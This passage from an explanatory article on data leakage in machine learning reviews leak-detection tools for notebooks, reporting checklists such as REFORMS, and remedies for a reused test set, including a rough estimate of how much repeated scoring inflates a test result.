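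The tool raised 27 alarms across 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions, and data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of the alarms to be real leaks. In one, the programmer had ended the training data one row too late, so that row was in both the training and the test data. The analysis took less than a second for over 99% of the notebooks.

The 25 leaks came from at most 16 notebooks, fewer than 1% of the total. Yang and colleagues' program, however, reported preprocessing leakage in about 56% of 670 Kaggle notebooks. Kaggle gives contestants the test features without the labels, and many contestants combine these with the training features before preprocessing. The two studies used different sets of notebooks, and Urban and colleagues didn't measure how many leaks their tool missed, so notebooks it didn't flag may still contain leaks.

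*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds Yang and colleagues' analysis into an extension for a popular code editor. The extension highlights the line that causes a leak and offers a correction, such as moving the split above the preprocessing. Truong and colleagues didn't measure the extension's accuracy and relied on figures from an earlier test. In that test, 40 of the 41 leaks the program reported were real, but it missed 19 others.

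These tools don't analyze what the data mean, so they can't detect that two records belong to the same patient or that a feature stands in for the outcome. They also can't detect that a team has used the same test set in another notebook. Their warnings don't indicate how much a leak matters. Scaling before the split triggers the same kind of warning as feature selection before the split, although scaling usually has a negligible effect on the score.

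### Reporting checklists

Checklists can cover problems that depend on what the data mean. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which researchers have to argue that:

- the test data stayed separate from the training data at every step
- each feature is legitimate for the scientific claim
- the test cases come from the population the claim is about.

They report that the sheet would have revealed the leaks in all four civil-war studies. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they already knew what the errors were. They also note that researchers can fill in the sheet incorrectly, that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that authors and reviewers need some expertise to use it.

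*REFORMS*, a checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on, covers the reporting of a whole study, from its design decisions onward. These details would help readers judge how much opportunity there was for selection. But Roth argues that documentation alone has failed, since textbooks have warned against these errors for over a decade, and that software should block leaky analyses. The two approaches deal with different problems, because software can prevent a second scoring of the test set, but a person has to judge whether a feature would be available at prediction time.

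### If the test set has already been seen

LeakageDetector can rewrite code that trains on the wrong data. For a reused test set, it only inserts a placeholder for loading new test data, because changing the code cannot undo the influence of the earlier scores.

The best solution is therefore to collect new cases. The hospital team could freeze its model and score it on the next few hundred patients. This would also show whether the model still works later, though a lower score could reflect a change in the patients, an inflated earlier estimate, or both.

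A fresh random split of the same 300 patients gives a much weaker test. If the new test set has 60 patients, about 12 will come from the old test set and the other 48 from the data the team used to build its models. All 60 may have influenced which configurations the team kept. A new split helps only if the team reruns the entire search from a list of configurations chosen without using the earlier results, which is hard once people have learned what works on these patients.

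If neither option is possible, the team should disclose how often it scored models on the test set and what it changed afterward. It should also call the result a validation score, as Yang and colleagues recommend for any data used repeatedly in evaluation. A rough calculation can help readers judge how inflated the score is. If the team scored 10 equally good models with a true accuracy of 80% on the 60 test patients and kept the best, its score would exceed the true accuracy by an average of about 8 percentage points with independent noise, or 3.6 points with a correlation of 0.8 between the scores. These figures assume that the team fixed all 10 models in advance, and the excess could be larger if earlier scores guided later models.
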